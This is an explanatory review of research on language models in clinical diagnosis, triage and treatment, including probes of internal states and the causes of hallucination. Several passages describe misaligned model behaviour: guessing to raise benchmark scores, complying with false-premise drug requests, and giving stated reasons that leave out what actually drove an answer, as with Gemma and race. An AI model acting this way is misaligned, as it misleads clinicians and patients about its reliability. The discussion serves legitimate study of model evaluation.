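Prompting a model to reason only makes it write more before it answers, whereas training can reward the steps that lead to correct answers. That would explain why such prompts so often fail to help, as in the early experiment on InstructGPT. It would also explain why models trained to reason did best on mARC and lost the least accuracy when Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer from the choices.

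### Why recognition is not the opposite of reasoning

Expert doctors rely on both recognition and reasoning, but much of this research treats evidence of one as evidence against the other. Doctors also fall into the same traps as models. On 20 of the 100 mARC questions, at least three of the five physicians gave the wrong answer, which doesn't mean that they can't reason.

For the same reason, a fall in the score measures at most how often a model has no other way to get the answer, not how often it relies on recognition. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly and 57 of the changed versions. It may have recognised all 63 and still been able to work out most of them when the familiar answer was missing. Llama 3.3 fell from 55 to 29. Unless the unusual format caused some of the errors, it had no other way to answer at least 26 of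 the questions it had got right.

Doctors need a language model to notice when a familiar pattern doesn't apply. Patients without adrenal glands exist, unlike the man without a brain, but in both cases a single fact cancels a rule that almost always holds. On mARC, the best reasoning models of 2025 handled such cases about as well as five physicians did. However, the test had only 100 questions, and each stated the decisive fact in a few lines of text, whereas on a ward someone has to find that fact first.

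## How do models handle realistic cases, and is good performance all that matters?

Whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the clinician's work. The woman who flew in from Australia and seemed to have a clot in her lung may have mentioned only her pain. Someone else would then have had to ask whether she had travelled, notice her swollen calf, and decide to record both findings but leave out her new job, her old knee injury and everything else that didn't matter. Because the irrelevant details have been removed, the mention of the flight is itself a clue.

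A high score on complete vignettes shows that a model can interpret findings that other people have collected. Researchers have to withhold information to test whether the model could have collected those findings itself.

### Cases that arrive in stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A model that got one stage wrong still received the information for the next.

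A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. In the paper, Rao and colleagues report only that the failure rate for differentials often exceeded 80%. They conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

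The scoring rule explains some of this. The questions asked for every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included all the right options and none of the wrong ones. Suppose that a model judges each option correctly 85% of the time and that its errors are independent. For a question with n options,

P(whole answer correct) = 0.85ⁿ

That gives 85% for one option, 44% for five and 20% for ten. A model with the same skill throughout would therefore fail 80% of ten-option questions. The 85% is invented, but this rule is bound to lower scores most for long lists of possible diagnoses.

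Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy score, which must have allowed partial credit because the models averaged between 81% and 90% overall. On that score, the models did 21 points worse on differentials than on final diagnoses, a much smaller gap than the one between the failure rates.

The study's combined score is also easy to misread. It plots accuracy in the five areas as a five-sided shape and measures the shape's area, which works out as

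score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

where each a is the accuracy in one area. A model with 88% in every area gets 0.77, so the score is roughly the square of the accuracy. Grok 4's 78%, the highest score, doesn't mean that it got 22% of the questions wrong.

No clinicians took the test, so it can't show that clinicians handle differential diagnosis better than models do. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, but models trained to reason still did better than the others.

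### Models that have to ask

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) tested 32 models that had to request information about each patient. A blood-cancer specialist invented 20 difficult cases, so the models couldn't have read about them. Each case had three rounds, covering a first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and the final work-up with genetic results. In each round, a model could request one item at a time until it committed to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

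The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. Models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis, 58.8% on treatment and 43.6% on differential diagnosis. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where several requested one or two items and never looked at the genetic results. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

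The correlation doesn't establish this, because a stronger model may be better at both asking questions and interpreting the answers. A more direct test would give each model the complete file and measure how much its score rose. Requesting more information also isn't always better, since a good doctor doesn't order every available test.

Braitsch and colleagues also report that many models started with a correct diagnosis and lost it by the third round. This sounds worse than it was:

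| Diagnosis | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.7% | 41.6% |
| Partly correct | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Wrong | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| Score, with half credit for partly correct | 65.9% | 65.0% |

Plainly wrong diagnoses became rarer, but so did correct ones, because the standard for a correct answer rose. In one case, a model that answered "acute myeloid leukaemia" in the last round got half credit unless it added the subtype and risk group. This is reasonable because the choice of treatment depends on those details, but omitting them is a different failure from persisting with the wrong diagnosis.

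Models did sometimes keep their early answers. Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 never became correct. The newer models did much better than average. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The best score among the tested models was 68%. Braitsch and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that larger models alone are unlikely to exceed, but more recent models tended to score higher.

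### Comparisons with physicians

The most favourable evidence comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which *Science* published in April. They compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in several experiments, one of which used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two senior physicians read the text recorded so far and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

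| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. This seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, who found models weakest at the start of a case. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. In the emergency study, a list scored well if it contained the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it. In the staged cases, a model failed if its list differed at all from the answer key. A model could therefore include the right disease and still fail, though including it matters more to the patient than matching the key.

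The abstract slightly overstates the results when it says that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did. On six older cases that had never been made public, its lead over physicians using ordinary resources could have been due to chance (p = 0.055). The first version was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and the published version dropped "superhuman".

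Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the emergency department, a nurse or doctor had already spoken to each patient and written down what seemed important. The two physicians in the comparison also worked only from text and couldn't see how ill the patient looked.

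A system can also question patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE before an urgent appointment. AMIE kept a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used them to choose its next question. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three in 75%. Graders who didn't know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the clinicians'.

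The clinicians had received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. The cases were also easier than average, because staff had ruled out emergencies and each patient had a single main complaint. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that language models in general can't gather information. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 without extra medical training, so much of its performance must come from the instructions and structure around the model.

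Models do worse than doctors in some comparisons. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right in an exam on prenatal diagnosis, but on questions about patients even the best model scored up to 25 points lower than the chief physician.

### Choosing a treatment

Many people expect models to be worse at treatment than at diagnosis, because the best treatment depends on more than the disease. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, the physician Andrew Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is likely to kill him first, and has watched a friend suffer after radiation. His doctor recommends monitoring. Both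 decisions are right, but the reasons they differ don't appear in the biopsy results.

In written cases, though, models have not done worse than doctors at treatment. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives scores out of 100 for plans in about 150 primary care cases:

| | Choice of tests | First treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 3.7 |
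| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 9.2 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 5.7 |

The models and the physicians all scored lower on treatment than on tests, and the physicians' drop was in the middle of the range. If models had a special weakness in treatment, their drops should have been consistently larger than the physicians'.

AMIE also did well in a study with actors as patients. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians over three visits in each of 100 scenarios. Specialists rated its recommended treatments appropriate in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, compared with 62% to 71% for the physicians. The researchers built the scenarios around British clinical guidelines, and AMIE could search those guidelines for every patient.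 The physicians could search them too, but presumably less thoroughly in the time they had.

With real patients, AMIE's plans were about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians knew what their clinic could offer and had met the patient, while AMIE had only a text chat. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) similarly reports that most models matched physicians on ordinary decisions about who needs care but recommended unnecessary care more often.

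Graders of written plans can also give credit for thoroughness that a busy clinician has no time for. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, models scored above clinicians on most measures of quality, but their answers were much longer, so they had more room to mention everything on a grader's list.

So the doubt about treatment mostly concerns what a model has been told. If the second man's record mentioned his heart failure and his friend, a model could take both into account. But patients often don't volunteer such things, and many only work out what they want while talking to someone.

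### Do good reasons rule out pattern matching?

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) go further than most researchers and draw a conclusion about how models reach their answers. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, agreed on diagnoses and wrote down their reasons. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then received each patient's history, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. Three of the ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, also acted as a jury and scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 5 against the specialists' conclusions. The researchers found no sign that the jury models favoured their own answers.

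On 139 cases picked mostly at random, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.45 for diagnosis, while the diagnoses in the hospital's own ward notes averaged 2.88. The ward doctors worked under pressure, and their notes were often brief. The models also had the finished file, including the results of tests the doctors had chosen to order. Bassett and colleagues excluded patients who lacked an essential test for the suspected condition, such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. A model could therefore infer from a file what the doctors had suspected.

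The jury also scored the reasons each model gave. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the diagnosis scores, and the two never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues write that this close match "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", though they say that fully answering whether models reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their study.

The correlation does rule out boilerplate, since a model that gave the same vague reasons for every patient would not produce it. But it is no evidence against a model that picks a diagnosis because the case looks familiar and then writes out the textbook argument for it. Such a model would also produce a high correlation, because its argument would resemble the specialists' reasons when the diagnosis was right, but not when the diagnosis was wrong and the argument was for some other disease.

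The scoring made a high correlation almost inevitable. The study defines good reasoning as a match with the specialists' causal story and key findings, and the same jury gave both scores. The paper is also inconsistent about what the jury saw. The reasoning score requires a comparison with the specialists' reasoning, but the paper describes the jury as having no access to it. If the jury didn't see it, they had to judge the reasons mainly by the diagnosis.

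Braitsch and colleagues got a very different result when they graded reasoning without reference to the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the written reasoning of 17 of their 32 models, using only the information each model had at the time. The reasoning passed the threshold for high quality in 91% of evaluations, although average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%. Models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate, but well-argued answers were often wrong.

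A model's reasoning can get full marks even when it leaves out a key finding, as in one of the two examples that Bassett and colleagues print. A patient collapsed and developed weakness on the right side and trouble speaking. The specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, because the scan showed no bleeding. The model reached the same diagnosis, but wrote that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without stating what the scan showed. The specialists gave its reasoning 5 out of 5, although this finding separates the two kinds of stroke, and drugs that dissolve a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding.

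Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for the reasoning a model writes, to distinguish it from whatever process produced the answer. They say a score for expressed reasoning is not direct evidence of a model's internal process. To get such evidence, researchers would have to change the clinical findings or the written reasoning and see how the answer changes.

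The other printed example would suit such a test. The patient had acute hepatitis B, and the model's explanation included a positive result for core IgM, an antibody that usually indicates a recent infection. Researchers could change only that result to negative. If the model had relied on the antibody, its answer should now include the possibility of a long-standing infection that has flared up. If the answer was still "acute hepatitis B", with other findings given as the reason, the original explanation was at least partly a justification after the fact. Something similar happened with the Gemma models. Their answers changed when researchers strengthened a feature linked to race, but their stated reasons never included race.

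People also invent reasons. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Doctors who recognise a disease at a glance and then write up the supporting findings may be doing much the same. So a model that writes its reasons after the fact may still understand medicine, but those reasons aren't good evidence that it does.

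### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers as long as they are reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. They use both because experience and trials have shown the drugs work. London thinks doctors should judge AI systems the same way, and use them only for tasks on which the systems' accuracy has been carefully tested.

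London also points out that explanations can mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. This seemed sound because survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die. Doctors who trusted a trial published in 1991 over their understanding of the heart saved lives. In that trial, 63 of 755 patients given either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

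Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument about medical algorithms in their 2021 paper *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People trust their eyesight this way without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: checks that the software works as designed, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change, its record in earlier use, and the expert knowledge that went into it. They add that a justified result doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do, which also depends on the patient's values.

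On this view, a model understands medicine in the sense that matters to patients if it performs well. A patient with a clot in the lung needs the right diagnosis, whether or not the model also grasps mechanisms or its words refer to anything, though those questions may interest philosophers.

### Patients unlike those in the test

The main objection is that nobody can test a system on every kind of patient. A measured accuracy belongs to a particular mix of cases. Suppose a model is right about 95% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the test cases are unfamiliar, it scores

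0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%

In a clinic where 30% of the cases are unfamiliar, the same model would be right only 81.5% of the time, even though its test result was correct for the patients in the test.

Rare exceptions are the hardest to test. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has no adrenal glands, and a hospital wants to be 95% sure that a model is wrong about fewer than 10% of such patients. The hospital would need to see the model handle about 30 of them without an error, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. A trial that enrolled patients as they arrived would need about 300,000 people to include that many. Researchers could instead seek out such patients or write cases about them, but only for exceptions that someone has already thought of.

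Someone who understands potassium balance doesn't need a separate test for each exception. Understanding gives people a reason to trust a judgment about a case unlike any they have checked. By London's standard, James Lind was right to treat scurvy with citrus, but his evidence didn't cover heated juice.

The comparison with drugs also gives only limited support to black-box models. Doctors may not know why lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys excrete it and handle it much like sodium, so they can predict that dehydration or certain diuretics will raise it to dangerous levels. Lithium also stays the same, while companies replace their models every few months, and each new model may fail on different patients.

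Supporters of reliability can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that the doctors who gave drugs for extra heartbeats also thought their understanding covered a new case, and were wrong. A judgment based on understanding still needs testing whenever testing is possible. The two kinds of evidence are therefore complementary. Perturbation tests and experiments on a model's internal states can suggest where its reliability is likely to end, and trials can check. For a narrow task with a steady supply of similar patients, a good trial may be all that anyone needs. A trial is much less likely to be enough for a general chatbot that answers anyone's questions about any illness.

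### The same model in different hands

A model can fail when people use it, even if its accuracy has been measured well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led by University of Oxford researchers and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gives an example. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations and were asked which conditions might be responsible and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

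When the models worked alone from the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either measure.

The models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, often because users had left out important details. Users then left many of these conditions out of their final answers, partly because the models had also suggested wrong ones. *The Doctor*, the magazine of the British Medical Association, describes this as a two-way communication breakdown. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers concludes that a chatbot might be able to identify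 what is wrong, but people who ask it about their symptoms may still end up no closer to the answer.

When tested alone, the models received the complete vignette, while the users had to decide which parts of it to type. The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient, but neither those results nor high scores on exam questions predicted how well real people would do.

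All three models were old by the time the study appeared, and the participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than worried patients would. A newer model that asks good questions could do much better, as AMIE did in the Boston clinic. But these objections support the main point, that patients need a reliable combination of model, software and user. The 94.9% only measured how well a model did when given a complete description. Ordinary technical limits matter for the same reason. In the Johannesburg study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a diagnosis for only 197 of the 300 patients, mainly because it accepted no more than 100 images at a time, and its average score left out the rest.

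Doctors get more out of models than the public did, but they often give up a correct answer when the model offers a wrong one with a citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 35% of the time if the model's answer had a citation and 92% of the time if it didn't.

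Whether citations help therefore depends on how often the model is the one that is right. Let p be the share of such disagreements in which the model is right and the physician wrong. Citations raise the physicians' accuracy only if

0.77p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.34p + 0.92(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 57%. The figures compare different questions, and those with good citations may have differed in other ways too, so the threshold is only rough. But a model could be right more often than the physician in these disagreements, say 55% of the time, and its citations would still make the physician's final answers worse.

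## Why do fluent answers go wrong, and can a model tell when it does not know?

Doctors could work quite safely with a model that was sometimes wrong if it showed them which of its answers to doubt. Whether a model can do that depends partly on why it goes wrong. Sometimes its internal states contain the information it needs, but its answer doesn't reflect it. In other cases, the model never had the information and fills the gap with something plausible. A reader can't tell these two failures apart.

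### Did the triage model know?

*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), by Sanjay Basu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure the first kind of failure in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that someone should act on. The model caught 65 of the 144 messages that physicians had judged hazardous, or 45%. But a linear probe trained on the model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

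They got 53 by subtracting 45.1% from 98.2%, but the first figure is a share of hazards and the second is an AUROC, which measures ranking. Their other figures allow a proper comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the messages correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe caught at least

(144 − 15) / 144 = 90%

That is still 44 points more than the model, so the faulty subtraction turns out not to matter much.

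The scoring method matters more. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor" or "same day", so a reply that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. A less strict program counted 105 of the 144 hazards (73%) as caught, and the minimum gap shrank to 17 points. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, for which seeing a doctor is not obviously the right advice.

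The probe may also have had an easy task. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A rule that recognised only the source, and ranked everything the physician wrote above every real message, would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (132/144 − 68/256) / 2 = 0.83

Basu and colleagues don't report how well the probe did within each source, but the overall figure sets a lower limit. Pairing each hazard with each harmless message gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranked fewer than 700 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both messages in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all the errors fell there, the probe ranked 92% of those pairs correctly, so it must have picked up much more than the source.

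The probe may have picked up little more than vocabulary, though. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little except turn words into numbers. The researchers averaged the states of all the tokens in a message, which at that layer gives something close to a list of its words. Words like "overdose" might be enough to identify most of the hazards. An obvious control would be a simple classifier trained on word counts, without any language model. If it also scored 0.96, the probe's score would not be evidence that the model understood the patient was in danger. The probe had also learned from physicians' labels what they count as a hazard, while the model had only a short instruction.

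Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing the models' internal states. They tried one of them on Steerling-8B, a model built to route its calculations through named medical concepts. The table gives the main results, with the stronger settings for the last two methods:

| Change | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
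| Suppress hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts (control) | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthen 20 hazard features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift layer 22 towards the average caught hazard | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shift layer 23 towards the average caught hazard | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the last row may be too favourable. The researchers calculated the direction of the shift from the same messages they tested it on. The results also cover only the hazards, so they don't show whether the shift simply made the model send everyone to a doctor, which would correct missed hazards but be useless. The complete failure in the third row is also weak evidence, because the team trained its own sparse autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active at once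 instead of a handful.

The study shows that the model's replies didn't fully reflect the danger-related information inside it, but this doesn't establish that the model had concluded a patient was in danger and then failed to say so.

### The same advice as a letter and as a paragraph

Scoring also became the main issue in a public dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The chatbot had to choose one letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It chose a less urgent option than D in 51.6% of the emergencies.

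That figure comes from 33 failures in 64 answers, all about two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the failures. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested ChatGPT Health on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it got all 128 answers right.

In the other five failures, the chatbot looks more like it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. The patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. In one answer, the chatbot wrote that the case best fitted early or mild ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency, but it still chose C. All five failures occurred when the case included laboratory results. Without them, the chatbot chose D every time. It described the normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring, so the laboratory results seem to have distracted it from the diagnosis.

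One of the journal's reviewers objected that patients don't ask for single-letter answers, and that the chatbot might give more cautious advice if it could answer freely. The researchers kept the format because it makes scoring reproducible, but acknowledged the limitation.

Another team tested the objection and got opposite results in two experiments. The second appears in the revised version of their paper, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first, three models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 0%, 16% and 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. In the second, the team gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the original researchers' own cases. The table shows how often they recommended the emergency department,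 with a range where two graders disagreed:

| Case | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
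| Share of emergencies under-triaged | 17% | 50% | 21% |

This time, free text made the models look worse, in large part because graders had to turn each paragraph into a letter. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. A doctor on the telephone might say much the same, but the graders, which were also language models, often scored this advice as C. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model hadn't been given.

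The team cautions that each format produced a new answer, so the models may also have given somewhat different advice. The paper's first title said that format, "not model capability", drives the failures, and the revised title changed "not" to "not only". The physician who checked the grading also doubted that D was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

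In a related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of format inside three small open models. They trained probes to separate possible emergencies from other cases using the models' internal states. For states recorded while the models processed the case, the AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. The format could hardly have changed this result, because the instructions about the answer came after the case and these models process each token using only the text before it. For states at the start of the answer, the AUROC was lower, and in Qwen3-8B it was no better than guessing.

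The researchers conclude that the format probably has its effect when the model selects an answer. But the AUROC fell about as far in free text as with letters, so the fall can't explain a difference between the two formats. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases, while always choosing C would have been acceptable in 38, so some information about urgency probably reached its answers by a route that the probe missed.

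### Doing what the user asks

Drug names provide cleaner evidence that a model can have a fact and not use it. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so no one can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that treated two names for one drug as different drugs. The same models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier work, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47.

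The researchers then added a sentence telling the models they could refuse. GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. The added sentence contained no pharmacology, so the knowledge behind these refusals must have come from the models. When the prompt also told them to recall how the two names were related, each model refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

This is better evidence of unused knowledge than the triage probe, because it doesn't depend on a separately trained classifier. It also suggests that models comply because post-training rewards them for doing what users ask. A request to explain why one drug is safer implies that it is, so a model may write the leaflet without checking the premise.

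More training can change this behaviour. After Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests, it refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't among the examples, up from 12, and gave the right reason for 79 of them. The training also carried over to other subjects, such as writers and their pen names. The researchers say that it didn't make the models refuse too much, but the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the retrained Llama with 12. A model can learn to refuse more requests without getting much better at telling which ones it should refuse. All five models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

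### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the preeclampsia experiment, also studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes answers when it lacks a fact instead of saying that it can't. They found "can't answer" features that lead the model to decline and seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features and Claude answered correctly. When they used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, Claude declined. The researchers then artificially activated the features for a known answer, and Claude wrote that Batkin plays chess.

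The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, but the model apparently lacked the fact needed to answer.

If medical questions work the same way, the riskiest ones are about partly familiar subjects, such as a drug whose name appears in thousands of documents but whose dose in severe kidney disease appears in only a few, rather than subjects a model has never encountered. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied one small model. Still, the false statement in their example came from a particular part of the process misfiring, which suggests that a model doesn't always produce true and false statements in exactly the same way.

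### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general, two-part explanation of why language models produce plausible falsehoods, usually called "hallucinations".

Next-token prediction can produce errors when a fact follows no pattern and so can't be worked out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, and a medical one might be the number of patients in an obscure trial. A good text predictor will continue "The trial enrolled" with some number, because real text does. If it never learned the right number, it has to spread its probability over plausible ones, nearly all of which are wrong.

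An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), already argued that a model can't be good at predicting text without some of this, even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues restate the result with an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training. The reason is statistical. When many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more of the same kind that don't appear at all. They also connect producing statements to judging them. When plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are accurate overall,

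rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of errors in telling true statements from false ones

where the second rate is for an even mixture of true statements and plausible falsehoods. So a model that would misjudge 10% of such a mixture should produce falsehoods about 20% of the time or more.

Someone who understands how the kidneys handle potassium can work out what an unfamiliar diuretic will probably do, but can't work out how many people enrolled in a trial. An invented trial size is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand physiology, much weaker than a wrong prediction about potassium. The earlier result doesn't imply that every system must make things up. A program that always answers "I don't know" never does, though it predicts text very poorly.

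The second part explains why post-training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 on average if it guesses on those 40 questions, but 60 if it answers "I don't know". Developers who choose models by such scores will keep choosing the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare these models with students who bluff in exams.

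They conclude that the tests people already use should stop penalising uncertainty. One way to do this is to take away k points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering pays only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point the break-even chance is 50%, with 3 points it is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. In the example, a penalty of 3 points would lower the guesser's average score to 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, while the honest model would still score 60.

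A hospital could set the penalty for a wrong answer to fit the harm, so that a wrong guess about a child's dose of morphine, which could be fatal, is penalized more heavily than one about which leaflet to print. But a model can act on that penalty only if it can roughly estimate its own chance of being right.

### Is the stated confidence worth anything?

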